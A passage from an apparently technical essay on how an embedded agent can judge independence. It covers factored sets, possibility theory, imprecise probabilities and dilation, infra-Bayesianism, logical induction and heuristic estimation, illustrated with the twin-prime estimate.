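Predicting the consequences of an action creates another difficulty. A Go player chooses a move partly by predicting what will follow, and what follows depends on the move. A causal graph with a single node for "what follows" therefore contains a loop. Garrabrant suggests treating the prediction as a coarser version of what happens. The prediction's history can then lie inside the history of the choice, which lies inside the history of the full outcome, so there is no loop. Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott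 Garrabrant*, objected that predictions can be wrong, in which case they aren't functions of the outcome. Garrabrant agreed but replied that the relationship may still be exact in a model that leaves out enough detail.

### Who supplies the factors?

In each of these examples, somebody outside the problem chose the factors. Demski and Garrabrant warn that anyone who describes a decision problem from outside has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". An embedded agent has to make that division itself.

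Filan asked how a person could find the factors of their own life, which can't be repeated many times. Garrabrant answered that inferring factors from data makes most sense when a trial can be repeated many times, and that the same applies to inferring Pearl's causal graphs. For embedded agents, Garrabrant mainly hoped that factored sets would replace graphs as a way to model them.

Another problem is that the two conditions are exact, while separation in the real world is usually approximate. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will pay the agent a dollar on a sunny day for being the kind of agent that carries an umbrella in the rain. This is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent on average, but it makes the second condition fail as completely as the $10,000 in counterfactual mugging does. Under a literal reading of the definition, a real agent might never observe anything.

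Also, nobody appears to have built an agent that uses this theory to make decisions. Shah notes that embedded agency partly motivated factored sets, but that the work had not yet gone beyond a few examples of causal inference.

Garrabrant replies to the first two objections that independence can be an assumption the agent makes in order to decide, rather than a fact it discovers about the world. For example, an agent that sees a coin land heads might assume that its decision has no effect on the worlds where the coin landed tails. This assumption may be only approximately true, but an embedded agent has to work with approximations anyway.

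On this view, choosing factors is like leaving most of the earlier days out of Icard and Goodman's weather model. But Icard and Goodman can measure how much information a simplification loses, and Garrabrant gives no such measure for structural assumptions. Suppose an agent assumes that its choice for rain doesn't matter on sunny days. This costs almost nothing if the agent only risks missing a one-in-a-million chance of a dollar, but in counterfactual mugging the same kind of assumption costs $4,950 on average. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs at least a rough idea of how likely the ignored worlds are and how much is at stake in them.

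## What can an agent without a prior do?

An agent normally judges how much an ignored possibility matters by weighting what is at stake by a probability. An agent without a prior lacks that probability, but it may know which worlds are possible, which would surprise it more than others, or that a probability lies between two limits. It may also know that two things come from separate sources. Any of this can support judgements of independence. The harder questions are whether the agent can still learn from evidence and reach a decision.

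### A bare set of worlds

Suppose somebody draws a coin from the bag of two bent coins, tosses it 1,000 times, and gets heads every time. An agent that knew the coins' chances of heads were 9/10 and 1/10, and started by considering each coin equally likely, would put the odds on the coin that favors heads at 729 to 1 after three tosses.

An agent with only a set of possible worlds learns nothing about the coin from all 1,000 tosses. Either coin can land either way on each toss, so 1,000 heads are possible with both. Evidence can remove worlds from the set, but it never favours some of the remaining worlds over others.

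The set is no better for prediction. If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, the chance of fewer than 400 or more than 600 heads is less than one in a billion. But all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences are possible, so an agent with only the set can't rule out any number of heads from 0 to 1,000.

The agent can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose it can pay $1 for a ticket that wins $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads at least 400 times in 1,000 tosses. The worst outcome of buying is losing $1, so the agent declines. Often the rule gives no answer. If crossing the street might end in a fatal accident and staying at home might end in a fatal fire, the worst outcomes are equally bad, so the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

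### Degrees of possibility

*Possibility theory*, which Lotfi Zadeh proposed in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed further, gives each world a degree from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely unsurprising). At least one world must have degree 1. The degree of an event is the highest degree among its worlds, not their sum. An agent that knows nothing can therefore assign degree 1 to every answer to a question, however many answers there are.

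Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Coping with the Limitations of Rational Inference*, use these degrees to express rules with exceptions. "Generally, birds fly" means that a flying bird has a higher degree than a flightless one. This rule doesn't imply that red birds generally fly. An agent could obey it by giving degree 1 to flying birds that aren't red, a lower degree to flightless red birds, and a lower one still to everything else, in which case red birds generally don't fly. To exclude this case, Benferhat and colleagues require the agent to make an extra assumption that a feature no rule mentions, such as redness, doesn't affect a world's degree.

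There are several ways to define independence with degrees. Suppose that a late bus has degree 0.5 and a burnt breakfast has degree 0.25:

| | Good breakfast | Burnt breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual bus | 1 | 0.25 |
| Late bus | 0.5 | ? |

*Minimum-based* independence requires the degree of each combination to equal the smaller of its two parts' degrees, so the missing entry is 0.25. A morning with both mishaps is then no more surprising than a burnt breakfast alone. *Product-based* independence requires the degree to equal the product of the two, which is 0.125, so both mishaps together are more surprising than either one alone.

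Both formulas resemble the definition of probabilistic independence, but whether they make one variable irrelevant to the other depends on how the agent updates its degrees. With products, the agent divides the degree of a combination by the degree of the evidence. With minimums, it keeps a combination's degree if that is below the degree of the evidence, and otherwise raises it to 1.

The minimum-based table has 0.25 in its last cell. If the agent learns that breakfast is burnt, the degree of a late bus rises from 0.5 to 1, because the two together are exactly as possible as a burnt breakfast. If it learns that the bus is late, the degree of a burnt breakfast stays at 0.25. So breakfast is relevant to the bus even though the bus is irrelevant to breakfast. With 0.125 in the last cell and product-based updating, learning either one leaves the other's degree unchanged. For example, a late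 bus given a burnt breakfast has degree 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5, as before.

Fonck therefore distinguishes no-interactivity, Zadeh's condition that the formula holds, from a stricter condition that learning either variable's value doesn't change the other's degrees. With minimums, the stricter condition requires at least one value in every pair to have degree 1, so two variables that each have a surprising value cannot meet it.

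The definitions also differ on the laws from earlier:

| Rule | Condition | Four semigraphoid laws | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | no-interactivity | yes | not always |
| Minimum | irrelevance both ways | yes | yes |
| Product | no-interactivity | yes | if all degrees are above 0 |
| Product | irrelevance both ways | yes | yes |

In *Conditional Independence and Markov Properties in Possibility Theory*, Vejnarová (2013) proves that the four semigraphoid laws hold for a family of rules that includes both of these. Her definition counts two conditional degrees as equal if combining each with the degree of the evidence gives the same result. In the minimum-based table, the smaller of 1 and 0.25 and the smaller of 0.5 and 0.25 are both 0.25, so a late bus counts as unaffected by breakfast. She uses this weaker equality to unify earlier definitions, including those of de Campos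 and Huete.

Three clocks that normally agree illustrate her counterexample to intersection. Agreement has degree 1 and every disagreement has degree ½. Under the minimum rule, once the agent has read either of two clocks, the other is irrelevant to the third. But the two together are relevant, since the third clock would normally match them. Intersection fails here even though every combination of readings is possible, which cannot happen with probabilities.

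A third rule, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds two degrees and subtracts 1, with a floor of 0. Fonck shows that no-interactivity and irrelevance coincide under this rule and obey all five laws. But after the agent learns that breakfast is burnt, a good breakfast still has degree 0.75, so most users would reject the rule.

### Letting surprises add up

Product-based independence matches the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, described earlier. If we turn each rank r into a degree of 2⁻ʳ, adding ranks becomes multiplying degrees. A late bus has rank 1, a burnt breakfast rank 2, and both together rank 3, which matches the degree of 0.125 in the product-based table.

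Ranks let the agent learn from the bag of coins. Each head from the tails-heavy coin and each tail from the heads-heavy coin gets rank 1, and the expected results get rank 0. After 1,000 heads, the tails-heavy coin has rank 1,000. If one toss had landed tails, the tails-heavy coin would have rank 999 and the heads-heavy coin rank 1. The agent then subtracts the smaller rank from both, which leaves 998 and 0, so one exception hardly matters.

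The minimum rule can't accumulate evidence in this way. If each unexpected result has degree 0.5, then 1,000 of them together still have degree 0.5, so 1,000 heads count no more than one. A single tail then cancels them all, because it leaves both coins at degree 0.5, and updating raises both back to their starting degree of 1.

An agent needs less knowledge to use minimums than to use ranks. Benferhat and colleagues treat the degrees purely as an ordering, so they only indicate which events are more surprising than others. To use ranks, the agent must judge how many small surprises equal a large one, which is closer to having probabilities. Even with ranks, it learns nothing from events it does not find surprising. If the coins landed heads 60% and 40% of the time, and the agent gave both results rank 0 for both coins, it could not learn which coin it had from any number of tosses.

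### Sets of probabilities

An agent can also consider many probability distributions at once. A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of distributions, where convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. An event's *upper* and *lower* probabilities are its highest and lowest probabilities under the distributions in the set.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the idea with an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, but the probabilities of green and blue can each be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet on red than on blue. No single distribution justifies both preferences, because green and blue would each need a probability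 below 1/3, but their probabilities must add up to 2/3.

A possibility measure defines a credal set if we read its degrees as upper bounds on probability. This fits the simplest interpretation in *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), which treats lower and upper probabilities as limits on a collection of precise ones. If a late bus has degree 0.5, its probability is at most 0.5, so a punctual bus has a probability of at least 0.5. Each bound is exact. A distribution reaches the upper bound for an event by giving that much probability to the event's most possible world and the rest to any world with degree 1. If every world has degree 1, the credal set contains every distribution, and the agent again has only a set of worlds.

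Even when possibility degrees are independent, the probabilities they bound may not be. The product-based table allows a distribution in which both mishaps happen with probability 0.125 and neither happens with probability 0.875, so the bus is late exactly when breakfast is burnt.

### Three kinds of independence

As *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) notes, independence has several non-equivalent definitions once probabilities are imprecise. Three matter here:

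- X and Y are *strongly independent* if they are probabilistically independent in every corner of the credal set, meaning every distribution that is not an average of others in the set.
- Y is *epistemically irrelevant* to X if learning Y never changes the lower and upper probabilities of X.
- X and Y are *epistemically independent* if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.

With a single distribution, all three agree wherever the conditional probabilities exist. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler blame much confusion on assuming that this agreement also holds for sets of distributions.

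Irrelevance can be one-sided. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, of which between 40 and 60 are red, and the urns may hold different numbers of red balls. A fair coin decides which urn somebody draws from. The probability of a red ball lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and learning which urn it comes from leaves those limits unchanged, so the choice of urn is irrelevant to the colour. But the colour is relevant to the choice of urn. If the first urn has 40 red balls and the second has 60, a red ball came from the first with probability 40/100. If the numbers are reversed, the probability is 60/100. An agent that sees a red ball therefore changes its probability for the first urn from exactly ½ to the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

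If both urns hold the same unknown number of red balls, the probability stays at ½ whatever that number is, and the colour and the urn are strongly independent.

Strong independence implies epistemic independence wherever the agent can condition. Learning Y does not change the probability of X in any corner. In an average of corners, the probability of X given Y is a weighted average of the corners' probabilities of X, so it stays within the original limits.

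The difficulty is to record strong independence. Chrisman (2013), in *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities*, considers two unrelated coins whose chances of heads each lie between 1/4 and 3/4. If the agent keeps only the lower and upper probability of every event, those limits also admit distributions that link the coins. One of them is:

| | Second heads | Second tails |
|---|---|---|
| First heads | 1/16 | 7/16 |
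| First tails | 3/16 | 5/16 |

Here the second coin lands heads with probability 1/4 overall, but with probability only 1/8 if the first coin does. Chrisman calculates that once the agent sees the first coin land heads, its limits on the probability of heads for the second widen from 1/4 and 3/4 to 1/8 and 7/8. The full credal set would not have this problem, because it holds more information than its lower and upper probabilities. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* stresses this point about credal sets in general.

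Chrisman also proves that the problem is widespread. The theorem concerns *2-monotone* lower probabilities, for which the values of two events never add up to more than the value of both happening plus the value of at least one happening. If B is irrelevant to A under such limits, and the limits for A and B together are the products of their separate limits, then either the probability of B is exact or the lower probability of A is 0 or 1. The limits from a possibility measure are always 2-monotone, so the theorem applies to them too.

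### When evidence widens the limits

Let X be a fair coin and Y a separately tossed coin that lands heads with unknown probability q. The agent learns only whether the two coins land differently (their XOR).

1. Both coins land heads with probability q/2, and both land tails with probability (1 − q)/2. So they match with probability ½, whatever q is.
2. If they match, X is heads with probability (q/2) / ½ = q.
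3. If they differ, X is heads with probability 1 − q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads widens from exactly ½ to the whole interval [0, 1], whichever answer the agent hears. Statisticians call this *dilation*.

Dilation can make free information seem harmful. Suppose a ticket costs 45 cents and pays $1 if X lands heads. Before hearing the XOR, an agent expects to gain 5 cents by buying the ticket. After hearing either answer, it can't rule out that X is certain to be tails, so if it goes by the worst distribution, it refuses the ticket and gives up the expected gain. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an agent with precise probabilities can expect to gain by using free evidence.

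Critics take dilation as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation can occur only if the agent's evidence leaves open some dependence between the two events. In the XOR example, X and the XOR are independent only if q is exactly one half, so the agent is not justified in treating the XOR as irrelevant to X. Learning Y would never widen the limits on the probability of X, because the two coins are independent for every q.

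An agent also cannot keep imprecise probabilities and forbid dilation. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note that if fair coins exist, a ban on dilation rules out every nontrivial interval of probabilities.

### One unknown or two?

In a game-show example from Chrisman, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four curtains. Jane picks curtain 1, and the host, who always opens two empty curtains she did not pick, opens curtain 4 and then curtain 3. If the prize is behind curtain 1, the host chooses at random which other curtain to leave closed. If Jane ignores the order in which he opened the curtains, she should assign probability 3/4 to the prize being behind curtain 2. But if she also takes the order into account and knows nothing about how the host chooses it, her lower and upper bounds on that probability become 0 and 1.

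This is because the order in which the host opens the curtains could encode where the prize is. Let a be the chance that the host opens 4 before 3 when the prize is behind curtain 1, and b the same chance when it is behind curtain 2. After the host opens 4 and then 3, the probability that the prize is behind curtain 2 is 3b / (3b + a). If a and b are separate unknowns, this probability can be anything from 0 to 1. If they are the same unknown, it is 3/4 for every nonzero value.

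The two urns raised the same question of whether the agent faces one unknown or two. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, make the answer explicit by naming each unknown choice. In their example program, a fair coin picks between two branches. One branch returns red with an unknown probability and green otherwise, and the other returns red with an unknown probability and blue otherwise. If both branches use the same name, the two unknown probabilities are equal, so green and blue are always equally likely. If the names differ, the probabilities can differ too, so the program might return red half the time and green half the time.

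In the standard approach, one unknown choice may depend on the outcome of another, so the limits can change with the order of a program's choices. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that named choices can come in any order, as long as separate parts of the program use separate names, and that the resulting limits are never wider than those of the standard approach.

Their later paper turns this into a working programming language. In one program, a robot must take two steps, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If each step has its own name, the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. An exact calculation checks every combination of extreme values, of which there are 2ᵏ for k names, or over a million for 20 names. A faster method computes with intervals, but its bounds may be wider than necessary.

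Names don't solve the problem of learning. Suppose the agent knows the biases of the two coins in the bag but nothing about how somebody picks one. The probability r of the heads-heavy coin can then be anything from 0 to 1. This is still true after 1,000 heads, because an agent that starts with r = 0 stays there. But a very rough prior can be enough. If the agent assumes that r is between 0.01 and 0.99, five heads multiply the odds by 9⁵ = 59,049, which raises the lower limit from 0.01 to above 0.998.

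### Planning for the worst distribution

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) introduced *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" is the set of all distributions with that property. The true world can belong to this set even if the agent is far too small to describe the other bits.

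The agent judges each plan by its expected reward under the distribution least favourable to that plan, and picks the plan with the highest result. Unlike an agent with only a set of worlds, it would buy the $1 ticket on 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, because every distribution in its set makes fewer than 400 heads extremely unlikely, though still possible.

If the agent updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, it may abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt, as the ticket on X shows. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by remembering what the plan would have earned if the evidence had been different. Suppose the agent planned to buy the ticket whatever it heard, and it now hears that the coins match.

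1. Had the coins differed, buying would have gained (1 − q) − 0.45 dollars on average. This case had probability ½, so the agent records ½(0.55 − q).
2. Buying now adds ½(q − 0.45). The total is 0.05 for every q.
3. Refusing adds nothing, so the total is ½(0.55 − q), which falls to −0.225 when q is 1.

The agent buys the ticket, as it would have before hearing anything. The limits on X are still 0 and 1, but they no longer change its decision.

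The same framework can handle predictors. A hypothesis may include a separate environment for each prediction of what the agent will do, with a rule that gives the agent infinite reward if it defies the prediction. An environment with a false prediction is then never the worst one, so the agent plans as if the predictor had predicted its policy correctly. Diffractor and Vanessa call this the "Nirvana trick".

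*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports experiments with a simple version of such an agent. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the arm that pays out more often also sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays out more often, but no prior over whether the world is risky.

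When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss compared with the best possible policy was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well, but one that thought only 1% of worlds were risky lost 609.6. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior lost only 0.4. An agent in a safe world loses 39.6 by choosing the worse arm 99 times.

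In another experiment, an unknown mechanism chose new chances of reward before every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees it 0.4 on average. It would do so even if the first arm kept giving more reward, because it treats each round's chances as a separate unknown, so past rounds don't help predict the next. This is sensible against an opponent who sets traps, but it can lose reward if the chances are stable.

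### Factors without weights

An agent needs a factorization to judge structural independence, but it doesn't need probabilities, because the fundamental theorem guarantees that the judgment holds whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the values of each factor. For example, an agent that knows two coins are separate factors can ignore one when predicting the other, even if it knows nothing about their biases.

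Structural independence also protects the agent from dilation. If two variables are structurally independent, learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged in every factorizing distribution, so the limits on that probability can't widen. The XOR of the coins has no such guarantee, because its history includes X.

The choice of factors also determines whether there is one unknown or two. If the two urns have separate contents, the agent needs a factor for the coin and one for the draw from each urn. The colour then depends on all three factors, so it is structurally dependent on the choice of urn. If the contents are the same, one factor for the draw is enough, and the colour is structurally independent of the choice of urn. Similarly, in Jane's game, the order in which the host opens the curtains can be its own factor or a separate choice for each position of the prize.

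Whether the 1,000 tosses are structurally independent depends on the factorization. If the only factors are the individual tosses, they are structurally independent, and the agent can't use 999 heads to predict the last toss. If every toss also depends on the choice of coin from the bag, the tosses are structurally dependent. The agent then knows that it should pay attention to past tosses, but not how much 999 heads should change its prediction.

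### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that an agent with a factorization already has a great deal of prior knowledge. Specifying a distribution over two coins takes three numbers, but only two if the coins are independent. The distributions that factorize therefore form a surface in a three-dimensional space, and a smooth prior over that space gives the surface probability zero. In this respect, a factorization excludes far more than the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 on the urns do. Those limits are also prior knowledge, as is the assumption that redness doesn't affect whether birds fly.

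An agent may still find it easier to identify the factors than to specify a full prior. Someone who watches two strangers toss coins in separate rooms has good reason to treat the tosses as separate factors, but no comparable reason to assume a particular bias for either coin. Structural independence therefore requires assumptions about where the variation comes from, but not a prior over the values of the factors.

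The Bayesian also objects that knowing the structure isn't enough to make decisions. Suppose the 45-cent ticket pays out on Y instead of X. An agent that knows the coins are separate factors can infer that X is irrelevant to the bet, but not whether to accept it. For that it needs at least a rough weight for heads, or a rule such as planning for the worst distribution. Such a rule can amount to an implicit prior. In the slot-machine experiment with changing chances, the infra-Bayesian agent chose as a Bayesian would if certain that the chances were 0.3 and 0.4. The paper also acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would have picked the same arm.

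*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent starts with degrees of possibility and changes to probabilities only when its remaining ignorance is small enough for the risk involved. This delays the need for a prior, but the agent still has to judge what level of ignorance is acceptable, and it must make some decisions before reaching that level.

Chrisman defends a view that suits an embedded agent better, in which a rational agent's deepest beliefs are a single precise distribution, but an agent with limited resources may be unable to work it out. It therefore reasons with a simpler model that treats some things as independent, and uses lower and upper probabilities to allow for the error. Suppose its deepest beliefs give a probability of 7/8 that two coins match, but it models the coins as independent. After it sees the first land heads, its limits of 1/8 and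 7/8 for the second are no longer a paradox, because they include the 7/8 it would have reached with unlimited time. The width of the limits also indicates how much precision the agent lost by assuming independence, which a structural verdict alone can't show.

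## Which notion suits an agent that is unsure of logical facts?

Limits on probabilities can allow for calculations that an agent has had no time to finish, but they don't show which calculations bear on one another. An embedded agent deciding what to think about needs to know whether one result would help it guess another that it can't work out. The definitions of independence given so far can't represent these connections because they treat every mathematical fact as already known.

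### A constant is independent of everything

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program the agent knows but whose output it hasn't seen. The output might depend on a coin toss that the agent didn't watch and can't work out by thinking. Or the program might compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, which the agent could work out but hasn't had time to.

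The digit is the same in every consistent world, so as a variable it has only one value. A variable X with one value is independent of any variable Y under all three notions:

- *Relational*: X's only value occurs in every row, so it occurs with every value of Y.
- *Probabilistic*: X has that value with probability 1, so P(x, y) = P(y) = P(x) · P(y).
- *Structural*: no factor is needed to fix X, so its history is empty and overlaps with nothing.

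The same holds given any Z. The digit therefore counts as independent of itself, and whether it is odd counts as irrelevant to whether it is a 7, although anyone who learned that it was even would know that it was not a 7.

Ordinary probability theory also doesn't allow the agent to be unsure of the digit. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. A statement can't be more probable than one it implies, so the agent must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

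If an agent's program determines its choice, that choice is also a constant, so the agent cannot use any definition of independence to work out what depends on the choice.

### Keeping every row that no proof has ruled out

One repair is to let the table of possibilities include rows that are inconsistent but have not been proved so. The agent lists some sentences, makes a row for every combination of truth values, and deletes a row only when a proof rules it out. It then applies the relational test to the remaining rows. Two unsettled sentences are independent exactly when all four combinations of their truth values remain.

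A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that the number of primes stays close to an expected pattern. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". Let R be the conclusion of one such result, and suppose that nobody could prove R without assuming the hypothesis.

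| Hypothesis | R | At first | After the proof of "if the hypothesis, then R" | After the proof of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | open | open | open |
| true | false | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| false | true | open | open | ruled out |
| false | false | open | open | ruled out |

At first the two sentences are independent. The conditional proof makes them dependent, since refuting R would then also refute the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude and written for the proof checker Lean. Only one row now remains, so both sentences are constants and count as independent again, because there is nothing left to learn about either.

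New proofs can therefore destroy independence or restore it. But deleted rows never come back, so two sentences that have become dependent stay dependent until the agent proves or disproves at least one of them.

With this repair, the table soon grows too large to store, and nobody knows a fast general method for working out whether a set of logical constraints leaves any row open.

It also errs in a dangerous direction, because it counts two things as independent when the agent hasn't discovered the connection between them. Suppose a predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, but the agent hasn't noticed that the two programs are the same. The agent can't rule out any of the four combinations of choice and prediction, so it treats the prediction as independent of its choice. In Newcomb's problem, it would take both boxes and find the large one empty.

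Finally, only a proof counts as evidence. An agent that has checked a formula for the first billion numbers has no reason to favour the rows in which the formula always holds, just as the agent that saw 1,000 heads learned nothing about the coin.

### Prices for unproved sentences

Logical induction gives such an agent probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process keeps proving theorems, while traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader is any strategy that a polynomial-time program can generate. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

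Suppose the agent hasn't run a certain program and prices both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at $1. A trader can sell one share of each for $2 and pay out at most $1, since the output can't be both. If the agent makes this mistake with one program after another, the trader's profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to keep the two prices from adding up to much more than $1, even for programs it has not yet been able to run.

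Until somebody proves or refutes a sentence, it's unclear what a share in it is worth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's shares in every truth assignment consistent with the theorems proved so far. This means they use a table of possibilities to judge the prices.

*Logical Induction* also gives an algorithm that finds suitable prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

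An agent with such prices can test whether two sentences are probabilistically independent. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give "this digit is a 7" a price of about 0.1 and "this digit is odd" a price of about 0.5. If the sentences were independent, the price of "this digit is a 7 and is odd" would be about 0.05. It is about 0.1 because 7 is odd, so the sentences are dependent. Unlike the table of possibilities, the prices also show how strongly the two sentences are related, and they can reflect a pattern that nobody has proved.

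Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which claims to reason about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. It also can't meet every reasonable demand, because no computable method whose beliefs are logically consistent in the limit can guarantee that its confidence in "every number has this property" will approach certainty as it verifies the property for more and more numbers.

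### Twin primes

A logical inductor learns by seeing which predictions come true. Mathematicians can also be persuaded by a good argument that falls short of a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the most common kind of such argument, which presumes independence. If an agent has estimates for P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related, it estimates P(A and B) as P(A) · P(B), and revises this if it later finds a connection. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in nearly this form in 2012.

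Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. How many pairs are there below one million? A number near t is prime with a probability of about 1/ln t, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with a probability of about 1/ln² t. Adding this up from 2 to one million gives about 6,247 pairs. (Christiano and colleagues use the simpler formula N/ln² N, which gives only 5,239 because it treats small numbers as if primes were as rare among them as near one million.)

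But the two events are related. If x is odd, so is x + 2, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. For each small prime p, one can compare the chance that p divides neither number under independence with the true chance:

| p | If independent | True chance | Correction | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 12,494 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 8,785 |
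| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 8,541 |

Continuing through all the primes multiplies the original estimate by about 1.32 and gives 8,248. The true number is 8,169, about 1% lower. If the pairs occurred at random at the predicted rate, a typical error would be the square root of 8,248, or about 91, so an error of 79 is unsurprising.

Structural independence explains why the corrections work. For example, the numbers from 1 to 30 can serve as worlds, with their remainders after division by 2, 3 and 5 as factors. This is a factorization because each combination of remainders belongs to exactly one number. "3 divides x" and "5 divides x + 2" use different factors, so one can multiply their probabilities without error, but "3 divides x" and "3 divides x + 2" use the same factor, so one has to count them together. Counting the allowed remainders for each factor gives 1 · 1 · 3 = 3 numbers for which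 neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, namely 11, 17 and 29. Assuming that x and x + 2 are independent would predict about 2.1.

The calculation avoids the problem of constants by choosing x at random, so "x is prime" varies from world to world. The *twin prime conjecture*, which says there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, is still a constant. If the agent treats each possible pair as an independent chance event, it gives the conjecture probability 1.

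This doesn't make the conjecture certain. The same reasoning predicts 6,247 pairs of consecutive numbers below one million that are both prime, and infinitely many overall. But 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability accounts for bad luck but not for a connection nobody has noticed.

The twin prime conjecture was still open in August 2026, according to Axiom Math's *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. Mathematicians have proved the weaker result that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. The Polymath8b collaboration lowered the bound on that distance to 246, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra lowered it to 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026).

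### Turning the presumption into a program

Christiano and colleagues would like a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, including accepting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments and presuming independence when no argument suggests a connection. They don't know of any estimator that has all six.

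If the program presumes independence everywhere, it can calculate the wrong probability for a circuit's output. For example, one small circuit has three random input bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate bits is 1. Each intermediate bit is 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 3/8 · 5/8 + 5/8 · 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 2/8, or 25%, because the two bits share an input and are usually equal.

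Here the structural test would have revealed a possible dependence, because both intermediate bits trace back to a shared input. The agent can therefore use structure to find where it is safe to multiply probabilities, and fall back on the presumption of independence for an estimate where structure shows only that dependence is possible.

Tracing often doesn't help, because everything shares inputs. Suppose an agent wants to know whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a widely used program that scrambles data into 256 bits, produce all zeros. Every output bit may depend on every input bit, and there are far too many inputs to try. If the agent assumes that the outputs are random and independent, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

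Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the agent estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further from the truth. Someone who chooses which true facts to mention can therefore mislead the agent. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

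### Are there coincidences without reasons?

An agent that presumes independence is betting that if two facts are strongly related, it can find out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a principle that supports this bet: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, one would expect an explanation. Assuming faithfulness is a similar bet about data, because it rules out independences that arise from a numerical coincidence.

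*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2025) turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map different strings of 3n bits to different strings of 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

To see how outrageous this is, let n be 10.

1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs of 30 bits that end in ten zeros.
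2. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so about 1,024 of them should do so.
3. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

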